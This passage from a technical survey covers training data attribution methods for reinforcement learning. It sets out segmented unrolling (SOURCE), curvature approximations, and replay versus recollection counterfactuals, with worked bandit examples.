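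An influence score for one occurrence of a training record also applies only to the run that produced it, and greater numerical accuracy would not change that. Lee and colleagues scored identical blocks in runs that differed only in minibatch size, optimizer or damping, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different random seeds were no closer. The pattern by type of data did recur, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts making up more than twice their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The scores can therefore help explain how one particular policy acquired a habit, but they do not show that the same record would teach another policy the same thing.

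All of these measurements come from models trained on fixed datasets, so how quickly the derivative grows in PPO or GRPO would have to be measured separately. The number of gradient steps suggests where to expect difficulty. A PPO round with 320 gradient steps is as long as the windows that failed on the 86-million-parameter model, although a small control policy with a low learning rate may tolerate more. The GRPO run in *DeepSeekMath* took one gradient step per round, so a hundred steps there would span a hundred rounds. Treating curvature as constant over a whole segment of training reduces the computation needed for long products and makes them easier to keep finite, but it adds another approximation.

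## Can the unrolling be done in segments instead of step by step?

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that cuts a training run into a few segments, usually three. It describes each segment by an average curvature and an average gradient, both measured at a handful of saved checkpoints, and replaces the step-by-step products with one formula per segment.

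SOURCE estimates a slightly different quantity from exact unrolling. Bae and colleagues expect the effect of a deletion on any single run to be noisy, so they estimate the average effect over runs that start from the same parameters but draw minibatches at random.

### What one segment contributes

Suppose the learner draws minibatches of $b$ records from a dataset of $N$, and segment $\ell$ has $K_\ell$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta_\ell$. SOURCE assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the average Hessian $\bar H_\ell$ and each record's average gradient $\bar g_\ell$ stay constant throughout the segment. It also assumes *independence*, meaning that Hessians and gradients at different steps, and in different segments, vary independently, so the average of a product is the product of the averages.

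Each step uses a given record $b/N$ times on average, and each use starts a shift of $\frac{\bar\eta}{b}\bar g$, so the step adds $\frac{\bar\eta}{N}\bar g$. The remaining steps of the segment each multiply that shift by $I-\bar\eta\bar H$. Adding up the steps gives a geometric series (dropping the index $\ell$):

$$\frac{\bar\eta}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^i\,\bar g=\frac1N\big(I-(I-\bar\eta\bar H)^K\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g\approx\frac1N\underbrace{\big(I-e^{-\bar\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g}_{\bar r}.$$

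Later segments then multiply the shift by $\bar S_\ell=e^{-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell}$, one matrix exponential each, and the influence of the record over the whole run is

$$\frac1N\,\nabla f(\theta_T)\cdot\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar S_L\cdots\bar S_{\ell+1}\,\bar r_\ell.$$

Each eigenvalue $\sigma$ of $\bar H$ is the curvature along one direction in parameter space, and the segment multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by $(1-e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma})/\sigma$. For example, if $\sigma=0.1$ and the segment has a hundred steps with a learning rate of 0.1, then $\bar\eta K=10$ and the multiplier is $(1-e^{-1})/0.1\approx6.3$. Multiplying out the hundred steps exactly gives almost the same number.

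The classical *influence function* of Koh and Liang, which assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, gives $1/\sigma=10$ here. Removing a record tilts the loss by $\frac1N\bar g$, and the minimum moves by $\frac1N\bar H^{-1}\bar g$, where the curvature balances the tilt. A gradient dot product summed over the steps ignores curvature and gives $\bar\eta K=10$ in every direction.

| Curvature $\sigma$ | Influence function | Summed dot products | One segment of SOURCE |
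|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Where the loss curves steeply, a hundred steps are enough to reach the new minimum, and SOURCE agrees with the influence function. Where the loss is nearly flat, the parameters have barely moved towards the new minimum when training stops. The influence function then overstates the record's effect by a factor of ten, and the dot product is almost right. SOURCE covers both cases and needs only the learning rate and the number of steps.

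Bae and colleagues also note that $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$ roughly follows the same curve. Users of influence functions routinely add a damping constant like this to keep the inverse stable, and usually have to tune it by hand. In the segment formula, the constant reflects the length of the run, with a shorter run corresponding to more damping.

If a second segment of the same length and curvature follows the first, it multiplies a shift along the direction with $\sigma=0.1$ by $e^{-1}\approx0.37$, which reduces the first segment's shift from 6.3 to 2.3. Along the direction with $\sigma=1$, almost none of the shift remains. Later training therefore erases what the model learned from early records along steep directions but keeps much of what it learned along flat ones.

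### Approximating the curvature

Computing the exponential requires the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\bar H$, which has too many entries to store for a large network. Bae and colleagues use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. Within a layer, one record's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's inputs and the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC assumes these two vectors vary independently, which factors the layer's curvature matrix into two smaller ones, and then refits the eigenvalues to correct some of the error. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and the two factors have $10^6$ each.

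EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix, a part of the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the model's outputs, as ordinary classification losses are. Every multiplier in $\bar S_\ell$ then lies between 0 and 1, so the scores cannot overflow as they did in the long runs of Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues. For the same reason, SOURCE with EK-FAC cannot represent a shift that grows during later training.

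### How well the segments predict retraining

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image, text-classification and language-modelling tasks, with models of up to 120 million parameters. They measured LDS on 100 random subsets, each with half of the data, and retrained 5 to 100 times per subset to average out the noise. With six checkpoints and three segments from a single trained model, SOURCE beat TracIn, influence functions and two other methods. When scores were averaged over ten models, it had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 image classification.

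SOURCE also outperformed the other methods in two settings that violate the assumptions of influence functions. In one, the networks trained for only three passes over data with 30% corrupted labels. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did better than both. In the other, a network trained for 20 passes on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 passes on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The aim was to measure how much the first stage affected the final network's behaviour on digits rotated by 30 degrees. SOURCE used one segment per stage. In both settings, SOURCE scores from a single model typically beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten models. However, when only one record was missing from the retraining set, the correlations of all the methods dropped sharply. Bae and colleagues attribute this largely to noise in retraining, so the test is a poor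 measure of how accurate the scores are for single records.

Segmenting is much less accurate than exact unrolling. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bergson*, an open-source library with its own implementation of SOURCE, by fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText and retraining it 400 times. Exact unrolling reached an LDS of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39 and EK-FAC influence functions 0.26. The comparison probably favours exact unrolling, because exact unrolling follows the particular run being studied while SOURCE averages over many. Even so, the gap is wide, and Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to exact unrolling that their computing resources allow.

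Some of the gap comes from EK-FAC rather than from the segments. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASTRA, a method meant to remove that part. An influence function needs the vector $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. One can find this vector by repeatedly checking a guess with a Hessian-vector product and correcting it, but the corrections are tiny in flat directions, so the procedure can take thousands of rounds. ASTRA rescales each correction with the EK-FAC approximation so that progress is about as fast in flat directions as in steep ones. It usually converged in fewer than 200 rounds.

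For a convolutional image classifier, where EK-FAC needs additional assumptions, ASTRA raised the LDS of influence functions averaged over several models from 0.25 to 0.6. It also improved SOURCE in most of the settings tested, since each segment's finite series can be approximated by an inverse of this kind. Stopping the iteration after $J$ corrections of step size $\alpha$ has the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, which mainly shrinks the flat directions. SOURCE relates damping to training length in the same way. The flat directions are worth computing accurately, since the LDS fell when only the steep ones were kept.

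### Keeping the order of the steps

SOURCE does not need to know at which step a record was used, and its scores cannot distinguish an early use in a segment from a late one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, keep the order and simplify the curvature instead. They replace the Hessian of each minibatch by the average of the outer products $gg^\top$ of its records' gradients. With this substitution, the product of step factors turns into a recursion over records. Let $e(z)$ be the shift in the final parameters that a use of record $z$ leaves behind, which they call its *data value embedding*. For a record $z^*$ used at step $s$, in the notation of the previous section,

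$$e(z^*)=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\Big[g_{z^*}-\sum_{t>s}\ \sum_{z\in\text{step }t}(g_z\cdot g_{z^*})\,e(z)\Big].$$

The first term is the starting shift. Each later record removes part of it, and more when its gradient is similar to that of $z^*$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one record per step, a record with gradient (1, 0) leaves a shift of (0.1, 0). One later record with the same gradient reduces this to (0.09, 0), and ten such records reduce it to (0.035, 0). A later record with gradient (0, 1) does not change the shift. The recursion runs backward from the last step.

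The embedding does not depend on the target, so a dot product with any target's gradient gives the score, without a backward pass for each target. To reduce storage, Wang, Song and colleagues compress each gradient by random projection. For a language model with 410 million parameters, computing the embeddings was about 16 times as fast as LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions. By this measure, records from the very start of training had a large influence on the final model, those from a long middle stretch had little, and influence then rose towards the end.

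On a small network trained with plain SGD, the segmented method's estimates had a high rank correlation with real deletions. The method looks less promising with Adam, because it produced the results for unrolling SGD in the comparison by Deng and colleagues, and those were the weaker ones. In their small fully connected network, using the wrong optimizer accounted for a larger share of the error at low learning rates and near the end of training. Matching the optimizer is therefore especially important when looking only a short way ahead, for example to the end of one PPO round.

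### Can a round serve as a segment?

All of these tests used fixed datasets. Two searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no published use of segmented unrolling in reinforcement learning. The Bergson library contains both SOURCE and a GRPO loss, but its case study does not use SOURCE. There, the GRPO loss defines the behaviour to explain, using rollouts scored by a judge model. The closest on-policy method, by Liu and colleagues, follows every gradient step. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) estimates the influence of prompts in reinforcement learning for language models by treating a whole pass over the data as one step with constant parameters, which amounts to a segment with zero curvature. The rest of this section is therefore analysis derived from the formulas above, not from experiments.

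A PPO round looks like a natural segment because the learner draws every minibatch from one fixed buffer. In the standard settings, treating the round as a segment would replace 320 steps with one formula. The equations of Liu and colleagues already have one matrix for each round, but each matrix is still a product of step factors.

SOURCE's formula fails for segments longer than one round because it assumes that any step in the segment may use any record, while a rollout appears in only one round. Suppose five rounds form one segment, the learning rate times the number of steps is 2 per round, and the curvature is 0.1 throughout. The formula gives every record a multiplier of 6.3. But a first-round record should get 4.1, because its effect fades over four later rounds, and a last-round record should get 9.1. The error is far worse at curvature 1, where the formula gives every record 1.0,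 but first-round records should get 0.001 and last-round records 4.3. The formula therefore can't be used to determine whether a habit came from round one or round five.

Gradients also change systematically within a round, because the policy moves away from the one that sampled the buffer. The KL penalty's gradient is zero at the first step and grows as the two policies separate. With clipping, a record's gradient can drop to zero partway through the round. Suppose a record has a gradient of 1 in the first four passes over the buffer and 0 in the last six, and later steps shrink a shift by 10% per pass. The true sum at the end of the round is 1.8. Replacing the gradient by its average, 0.4 in all ten passes, gives 2.6, because the average gives the record a nonzero gradient in the last six passes. Splitting the round into two or three segments would reduce this error. An investigator who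 wants the influence of a single occurrence can also use the gradient from the step where it occurred, instead of the average, and apply the exponential only to the steps that follow.

The curvature approximations are harder to repair. Take the policy from the first section that chooses A or B, with reward 1 for A, and let it choose A with probability $p=0.2$. Its expected return is $p$, so the loss is $-p$, and the second derivative with respect to $\theta$ is $-p(1-p)(1-2p)=-0.096$. The advantages are 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B, and the average squared gradient is 0.083. The outer products thus have about the right size but the wrong sign, and a shift that grows would appear to shrink. This happens because the true curvature keeps the sign of each advantage, while the outer product squares it, so records that encourage an action and records that discourage it contribute with the same sign.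 A KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ adds $0.16\beta$ to the true curvature at the start of a round, which makes it positive once $\beta$ exceeds 0.6. EK-FAC has a related problem, because PPO's loss is not convex in the policy's outputs and the guarantee against negative eigenvalues no longer applies. Liu and colleagues used gradient outer products in place of the Hessian when they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to be less toxic. The resulting scores were useful for choosing data there, but the experiment did not check whether the curvature was right.

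The independence of segments is doubtful too. On a fixed dataset, Bae and colleagues neglect only the correlation that comes from parameters changing gradually. In on-policy training, each round's buffer also depends on the policy that the previous round produced, so a policy that has entered a region where the loss bends downward will probably collect its next data from the same region. Suppose each of two rounds multiplies a shift by either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average product is 1 if the rounds are independent and 1.25 if they always have the same factor, and the gap grows with more rounds. The average also needs redefining, because another training run would have generated other rollouts and would not contain the record. One can still average over different shuffles of the saved buffers.

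How much computation segments save depends on the algorithm. SOURCE's computation grows with the number of checkpoints, and forty PPO rounds would need at least forty, each with that round's buffer, advantages and old action probabilities. That is more than the six in Bae and colleagues' experiments, but far fewer than 12,800 gradient steps. With a single gradient step per round, as in the *DeepSeekMath* run, a segment of one round would save nothing. One could follow an occurrence exactly through its own round and then carry the shift through later rounds in groups, using each group's average curvature. This requires curvature to change slowly from round to round, which nobody seems to have measured.

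Data value embedding suits on-policy training better in one respect, because it records each gradient at the step where the learner used it. It therefore doesn't mix records from different rounds or average away the effect of the ratio. The 20,480 occurrences per round, at 1,024 numbers each, take only about 84 megabytes to store. The method's weakness is that it approximates the Hessian with an outer product, so exact Hessian-vector products remain the safer choice for a small enough policy.

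Any test of segmented scores would also need a control that ignores the target behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) traced behaviours learned in GRPO training back to gradient steps. Every estimator aimed at a target behaviour did about 4.1 to 4.9 times as well as chance, but so did a control that used only the size of the gradient. The scores identified the steps where the model was learning but did not show which rollouts carried the behaviour. A segmented method could likewise pick out the right round only because the gradients in that round were large.

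Segmented unrolling misses the sampling effect however the segments are chosen, because the exponentials assume fixed data when they carry a shift forward. That assumption held in Bae and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits, where the second dataset was the same whatever the network had learned from the first. For a policy, Liu and colleagues add a separate term for the sampling effect in every later round, and an averaged version of that term could in principle be included in each round's exponential.

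## After the change, should the later rollouts be kept or sampled again?

Exact unrolling and its segmented approximations assume *replay*, in which the changed policy trains on the later rollouts that the original policy produced. Under *recollection*, the changed policy samples its own later rollouts. In supervised learning the two give the same result, because the data do not depend on the learner.

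### Two counterfactuals from one history

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines both precisely. It splits a run into a history $h$, which holds everything sampled up to and including the round that contains the occurrence, and a continuation $c$, which holds everything sampled afterwards. The occurrence has weight $1+\varepsilon$, and $\theta^\varepsilon(h,c)$ denotes the final parameters of a learner that trains on $h$ and then on $c$. At $\varepsilon=-1$ the occurrence contributes no update but stays in the history, so the car still drove that stretch of road but learned nothing from it.

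The replay influence is the derivative along one saved continuation:

$$I_{\text{rep}}(h,c)=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}f(\theta^\varepsilon(h,c))\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}.$$

Unrolled differentiation computes this quantity with the opposite sign. The weight here is $1+\varepsilon$ rather than $1-\varepsilon$, so a positive influence means that more weight on the occurrence raises the target.

Under recollection the continuation is random. Let $Q^\varepsilon(c\mid h)$ be the probability that the changed learner, starting from $h$, collects the continuation $c$. The recollection influence is the derivative of an average:

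$$\Psi^\varepsilon(h)=\sum_c Q^\varepsilon(c\mid h)\,f(\theta^\varepsilon(h,c)),\qquad I_{\text{rec}}(h)=\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\Psi^\varepsilon(h)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}.$$

If the continuation were held fixed along with $h$, nothing would be left to resample, and the definition would reduce to replay. If $h$ stopped a round earlier, the average would cover everything the car might have done in that round, so it would no longer measure the influence of the particular record. In Rege's model, the learner makes one update after each interaction. For PPO, the natural place to split is the end of data collection in the occurrence's round, since the remaining gradient steps of that round use a buffer that already exists.

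Liu and colleagues also define their leave-one-out effect with resampled rollouts, but as the difference between one retrained policy and the original. Fresh sampling alone would make that difference nonzero, even if nothing were deleted. Rege avoids this by comparing two averages that start from the same history.

Both factors inside the sum depend on $\varepsilon$, so the product rule splits the recollection influence in two:

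$$I_{\text{rec}}(h)=\underbrace{\sum_c Q^0(c\mid h)\,I_{\text{rep}}(h,c)}_{\text{expected replay influence}}+\underbrace{\sum_c \frac{dQ^\varepsilon(c\mid h)}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{0}\,f(\theta^0(h,c))}_{\text{sampling effect}}.$$

The expected replay influence is the optimization effect averaged over the continuations that the original learner might have collected. The sampling effect is the sum of the continuations' final target values, each weighted by the rate at which that continuation's probability changes. Because probabilities add up to one, these rates add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from the target $f$ doesn't change the sum. The sampling effect is therefore zero if no probability changes or if all continuations end at the same target value. It is large when the change favours continuations that end at unusually high or low values.

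### A two-round example

A two-armed bandit is small enough to work out completely. The learner pulls arm 1 with probability $p$ and arm 0 otherwise, and each arm gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Rege's learner updates the logit of $p$, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It adds $\eta/p$ after a rewarded pull of arm 1, subtracts $\eta/(1-p)$ after a rewarded pull of arm 0, and changes nothing after an unrewarded pull. Dividing by the probability makes up for pulling some arms less often. The target is the final value of $p$.

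The learner starts at $p=1/4$, where the logit is $-\ln 3$. In round one it pulls arm 1, receives a reward, and updates with learning rate $(\ln 3)/4$. The logit rises by $\frac{(\ln 3)/4}{1/4}=\ln 3$ to 0, so $p$ becomes $1/2$. If this occurrence has weight $1+\varepsilon$, the logit becomes $\varepsilon\ln 3$. Near $p=1/2$, $p$ changes a quarter as fast as its logit, so $p$ rises at the rate $(\ln 3)/4\approx0.275$ with respect to $\varepsilon$.

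In round two the learning rate is 2, arm 1 always pays, and arm 0 pays with probability 0.9. Three things can happen.

| Round two | Probability | Rate of change of that probability | Final $p$ | Replay influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward | 0.50 | +0.275 | 0.982 | −0.019 |
| Arm 0, reward | 0.45 | −0.247 | 0.018 | −0.019 |
| Arm 0, no reward | 0.05 | −0.027 | 0.500 | +0.275 |

The negative replay influences come from the division by $p$. If the learner enters round two with $p$ slightly above $1/2$ by an amount $d$, its logit is higher by $4d$, but the push from a rewarded pull of arm 1, which is $2/p$, is smaller by $8d$. The learner therefore ends round two with a lower logit than the unchanged learner. A rewarded pull of arm 0 also reverses the shift, because the push away from arm 1 grows by $8d$. In both cases $p$ ends near 0 or 1, where it barely responds to the logit,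 so little of the reversed shift remains. Without a reward, the whole shift of 0.275 remains.

Averaging the last column with the baseline probabilities gives the expected replay influence:

$$0.50(-0.0194)+0.45(-0.0194)+0.05(0.2747)\approx-0.005.$$

The sampling effect multiplies each final $p$ by the rate of change of its probability:

$$0.2747(0.982)-0.2472(0.018)-0.0275(0.500)\approx+0.252.$$

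The recollection influence is the sum, about +0.247. Under replay, the rewarded pull seems to have slightly discouraged arm 1, but recollection shows that it strongly encouraged arm 1, almost entirely by making another pull of that arm more likely.

The sign reversal seen with the derivatives disappears when the first update is deleted entirely. Without that update, the learner enters round two at $p=1/4$. If it then collects its own data, the average final $p$ falls from 0.524 to 0.284, a change of −0.240, close to the −0.247 that the derivative predicts. If it trains on the original learner's data, the average changes by −0.002. Both changes are negative, and the important difference is that the first is more than a hundred times as large as the second.

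The reversal also requires a large learning rate. At $p=1/2$, a rewarded pull multiplies a shift in the logit by $1-\eta$, which is negative only when $\eta$ exceeds 1. If the second learning rate is 0.1, the replay influence is 0.246 and the recollection influence is 0.272. Under the update rule, an unrewarded pull has no influence of either kind, which conflicts with Rege's explanation that the reversal comes from a learner pulling the worse arm, getting no reward and correcting itself. The proof uses the rewarded pull worked through here.

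### Replay information alone is not enough

Replaying more may not close the gap. An investigator could rerun the original learner from $h$ many times, learn how likely each continuation is, and record how the final target responds to $\varepsilon$ along each one. Rege calls these probabilities and responses the replay oracle and shows by example that they can still leave the recollection influence undetermined.

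In the example, the learner's state is a single number $\theta$. Its first interaction is always the same, and the first update sets $\theta$ to the occurrence's weight minus one, so $\theta$ is 0 in the original run and $\varepsilon$ in the changed run. The second interaction is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and 0 otherwise, where $\gamma$ is a constant of the environment. The second update replaces $\theta$ with that outcome, and the target is the final $\theta$.

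In the original run $\theta=0$, so the second interaction is 0 or 1 with equal probability for every $\gamma$. Along either fixed continuation, the final target is the recorded outcome, so $\varepsilon$ has no effect on it. The replay oracle is therefore the same for every $\gamma$, and the replay influence is always zero. But the average target under recollection is $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\varepsilon})$, whose derivative at zero is $\gamma/4$. The recollection influence is 2 when $\gamma=8$ and −2 when $\gamma=-8$. Reruns at $\theta=0$ can't distinguish these environments, however many are run, because $\gamma$ describes how the data respond when $\theta$ moves away from zero. A single batch of reruns with a changed learner would reveal $\gamma$.

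The example depends on the investigator not knowing $\gamma$. If the learner chose the second interaction as an action, $\gamma$ would be part of the policy's code, and the investigator could read it there. Rege's positive result generalises this observation.

### Known action probabilities make the effect recoverable

Suppose each later interaction consists of a context $x$, an action $a$ and a reward $r$, and that its probability, given the past, factors as

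$$D(x\mid\text{past})\;\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;P(r\mid x,a,\text{past}).$$

Only $\pi_\theta$ contains the learner's parameters. Dividing the probability of a continuation under the changed learner by its probability under the original one cancels every $D$ and every $P$, and leaves a product of policy ratios:

$$\Lambda^\varepsilon(c)=\prod_{s}\frac{\pi_{\theta_s^\varepsilon}(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s\mid x_s)}.$$

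Here $\theta_s$ and $\theta^\varepsilon_s$ are the parameters with which the two learners enter round $s$, after both have trained on the same continuation up to that point. The average outcome under recollection is then an average over the original learner's continuations:

$$\Psi^\varepsilon(h)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Lambda^\varepsilon(c)\,f(\theta^\varepsilon(h,c))\mid h\big].$$

The bandit satisfies the condition, so the formula should recover its recollection influence. If the first occurrence has weight 1.1, the learner enters round two with $p=0.527$, and the ratio is 1.055 for arm 1 and 0.945 for arm 0. Weighting the three replayed outcomes by these ratios raises the average final $p$ from 0.524 to 0.549. Dividing the rise of 0.0246 by the extra weight of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.246, which agrees with the derivative.

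Ordinary reinforcement learning environments meet this condition because their transitions do not contain $\theta$. The condition still holds if the reward depends on the past, as when a trainer refits a reward model to the logged responses. It fails if something outside the log reacts to the policy. For example, a training system might pick the next tasks by testing the current policy without recording the results. A changed policy would then get different tasks, which could not be identified from the logged data. Rege proves that the recollection influence cannot be recovered from the original learner's data in such cases. The proof uses the same construction with $\gamma$, now placed in the context or the reward.

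The result also requires that every continuation the changed learner could collect have some chance of occurring under the original learner. A policy that gives every action a positive probability meets this requirement, but a language model that samples only from its few most likely next words may not. The result concerns the full distribution of continuations, and a finished training run supplies just one draw from it. It doesn't cover how to turn that draw into an estimate or how noisy a long product of ratios becomes.

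### Small steps over many rounds

Rege bounds how much each later round contributes to the gap between recollection and expected replay. The bound is the product of the shift that survives to that round, the sensitivity of the sampling probabilities to the shift, and the range of expected final targets across the round's possible outcomes. In the bandit these are 0.275, 1 and 0.964, which gives a bound of 0.265, slightly above the actual gap of 0.252.

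Since a small learning rate produces a small shift and makes the outcomes of any one round matter less, it should shrink the gap. For the two-armed bandit, Rege proves a bound that holds as long as $p$ stays between some $c$ and $1-c$ and no learning rate exceeds $c/(1-c)$:

$$\big|I_{\text{rec}}-\text{expected }I_{\text{rep}}\big|\le\frac{L_f\,N}{16c^3}\;\eta_t\sum_{u>t}\eta_u,$$

where $N$ is the number of rounds after the occurrence and $L_f$ bounds the slope of the target. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, the right-hand side is proportional to $N^2\eta^2$. Rege summarises the result by saying that the gap is of order $\eta^2$ and that replay is accurate when steps are small. For a fixed number of rounds this is correct, because the influence itself shrinks only in proportion to $\eta$.

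But trainers who lower the learning rate usually train for longer. If $N$ grows as $1/\eta$, the bound no longer shrinks, though the real gap still might. The bandit's update rule gives an exact answer in a simple case, where both arms give a reward with the same probability $\mu$ and the target is the final logit.

Under recollection, a round adds on average $\eta\mu\big(p\cdot\frac1p-(1-p)\cdot\frac1{1-p}\big)=0$ to the logit, whatever $p$ is. A learner that starts a little higher therefore ends the same amount higher on average, and the whole shift survives. Under replay, a rewarded pull of arm 1 multiplies the shift by $1-\eta\frac{1-p}{p}$ and a rewarded pull of arm 0 multiplies it by $1-\eta\frac{p}{1-p}$. Weighted by their probabilities $\mu p$ and $\mu(1-p)$, these average to $1-\eta\mu$. After $N$ rounds, replay keeps on average

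$$(1-\eta\mu)^N$$

of the shift.

With $\eta=0.01$ and $\mu=0.5$, replay keeps 95% of the influence after 10 rounds, 61% after 100 and less than 1% after 1,000, while recollection keeps all of it. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of rounds from 100 to 200 still leaves 61%. The gap after a single round is of order $\eta^2$, but over $1/\eta$ rounds the gaps add up to a fixed share of the influence. An unstable policy is not the cause, since a learner that starts at $p=1/2$ typically moves only about 0.14 in the logit over 100 rounds at $\eta=0.01$.

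The same mechanism reversed the sign in the two-round example, but here it acts more gradually. When trained on another learner's data, the learner with the higher $p$ gets smaller updates towards arm 1 and larger updates away from it, so it drifts back towards the original. When it collects its own data, it also pulls arm 1 more often, and the extra pulls exactly make up for the smaller updates.

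How much of this carries over depends on the learner. The plain policy gradient adds $\eta(R-b)(1-p)$ to the logit after arm 1 and subtracts $\eta(R-b)p$ after arm 0, where $R$ is the reward and $b$ a baseline. If the arms have the same mean reward $\mu$, recollection again keeps the whole shift, while replay multiplies it on average by $1-\eta(\mu-b)p(1-p)$ per round. Without a baseline, replay keeps about 88% after 100 rounds at the same settings. With $b=\mu$, it keeps everything, and a learner that trains on advantages, such as PPO, is closer to this case. Even with a baseline, the two methods differ when the arms have different mean rewards. If arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, arm 0 always gives 0, and the baseline equals the current average reward, then at $p=0.2$ recollection multiplies a shift by $1+0.096\eta$ per round, while replay on average leaves it unchanged.

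Liu and colleagues prove a more reassuring bound for PPO-style training, where the gap between their full estimate and the optimization effect grows slowly with the number of rounds $H$. The gap is at most $e^\alpha H^\alpha-1$ times a bound on the size of the optimization effect, where $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate and on how smooth the loss and the policy are. After 100 rounds, that factor is about 6% with $\alpha=0.01$ and about 75% with $\alpha=0.1$. The proof assumes that the learning rate falls as one over the number of rounds since the occurrence, which keeps the total amount of later learning small. That total also matters most in the bandit, where replay keeps roughly $e^{-\mu\sum\eta}$ of the shift for small steps. The theorem doesn't cover a constant learning rate, and Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

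### Letting the future respond for a few rounds

Some methods fall between replay and full recollection. Rege lets the changed learner sample the data for $L$ rounds after the occurrence, then has the original learner sample it from then on. One can picture two learners, one with the changed weight and one without, training on the same data throughout. The changed learner keeps updating until the end of training, so only its influence on the data stops early.

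At $L=0$ this is expected replay, and when $L$ covers all the remaining rounds it is full recollection. The sampling effect is a sum of contributions from individual rounds, and depth $L$ includes the first $L$ of them. The error is the sum of the omitted contributions. One can bound it with the three quantities above and choose the smallest $L$ whose bound is tolerable.

This works well if the shift dies out quickly. If each round halves the shift and the later rounds are otherwise alike, three rounds of recollection include seven eighths of a long sampling effect. The bandit with equal arms is a harder case. At $\eta=0.01$ and $\mu=0.5$, with 100 rounds to go, depth $L$ accounts for

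$$(1-\eta\mu)^{100}+1-(1-\eta\mu)^L$$

of the full influence. That is 61% for $L=0$, 65% for $L=10$ and 83% for $L=50$. The missing part is spread thinly over all the rounds, so a short window recovers little of it. When shifts grow from round to round, as they can where the loss bends downward, the later contributions may even be the largest.

Rege reads the single-round scores of Hu and colleagues as approximations to a short window of this kind, with the target measured at a nearby checkpoint instead of at the end of training. On this reading they are answers to a narrower question, and a small $L$ does not justify treating them as estimates of the long-run effect unless there is a bound on the contribution of the omitted rounds.

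### Which counterfactual fits which use

Papers on influence in reinforcement learning often differ in which counterfactual they estimate, rather than in how they estimate it. Rege notes that an earlier workshop paper by several of the people who wrote RL-IF kept the later buffers fixed. Liu and colleagues instead define their effect using newly sampled rollouts. Neither choice is wrong in itself.

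Replay is the right standard when the later data will stay the same, as it does within each training window of RINSE, the filtering method that Liu and colleagues build on their scores. RINSE trains normally for a window of up to five rounds, scores all the records from those rounds and removes the most harmful ones. It then returns to the policy from the start of the window and retrains on the remaining saved records. The retrained policy collects no new data until the window ends, so replay matches what the algorithm does, and adding a sampling effect to the scores would count a change that does not occur. After the window, the policy samples again, and replay no longer captures the consequences of removing the records.

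The choice is less obvious for the car that chose "slower" too often. Replay measures how much the final habit depended on an early record, given everything the car went on to experience. Recollection measures what the car would have become, on average, had it not learned from that record. Recollection is needed to find out whether leaving the record out would have prevented the habit, since a real car would have driven differently afterwards. But the answer then no longer concerns only the run that happened, because it averages over later histories, most of which never took place.

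### One outcome or a distribution of outcomes

An average can also hide what a change does. In the two-round bandit, the average final $p$ is 0.524, but half the runs end at 0.982, 45% at 0.018 and 5% at 0.5. Deleting the first occurrence lowers the average by 0.240, mainly because the chance of ending near 1 falls from one in two to one in four.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines the influence of a training example as a measure of the difference between the distributions of outcomes with and without it. The paper considers supervised learning, where the starting parameters and the order of the minibatches are random, so training on one dataset can yield many different models. The measure may be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one must move probability to turn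 one distribution into the other.

These measures can disagree. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution most. Removing that second point moved the mean only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models far more uncertain. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues picked out examples whose removal should reduce the variance of a measurement while leaving its mean nearly unchanged, and retraining confirmed this.

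One way to estimate a distribution without retraining is to train many models, unroll each run separately, and shift each final model by its own estimated change. The shifted models serve as a sample from the distribution without the removed data. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the shifted models were closer than the original models to models that were actually retrained.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also attribute the poor results of single-deletion tests to noise in retraining. In the bandit, for example, the final $p$ has a standard deviation of about 0.47 from run to run. If an occurrence changed the average by 0.0024, a hundredth of the effect above, reducing the standard error to half the size of that change would take about 300,000 runs with the occurrence and as many without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that LDS scores only how well a method ranks changes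 in the mean, and they propose versions for changes in other features of the distribution.

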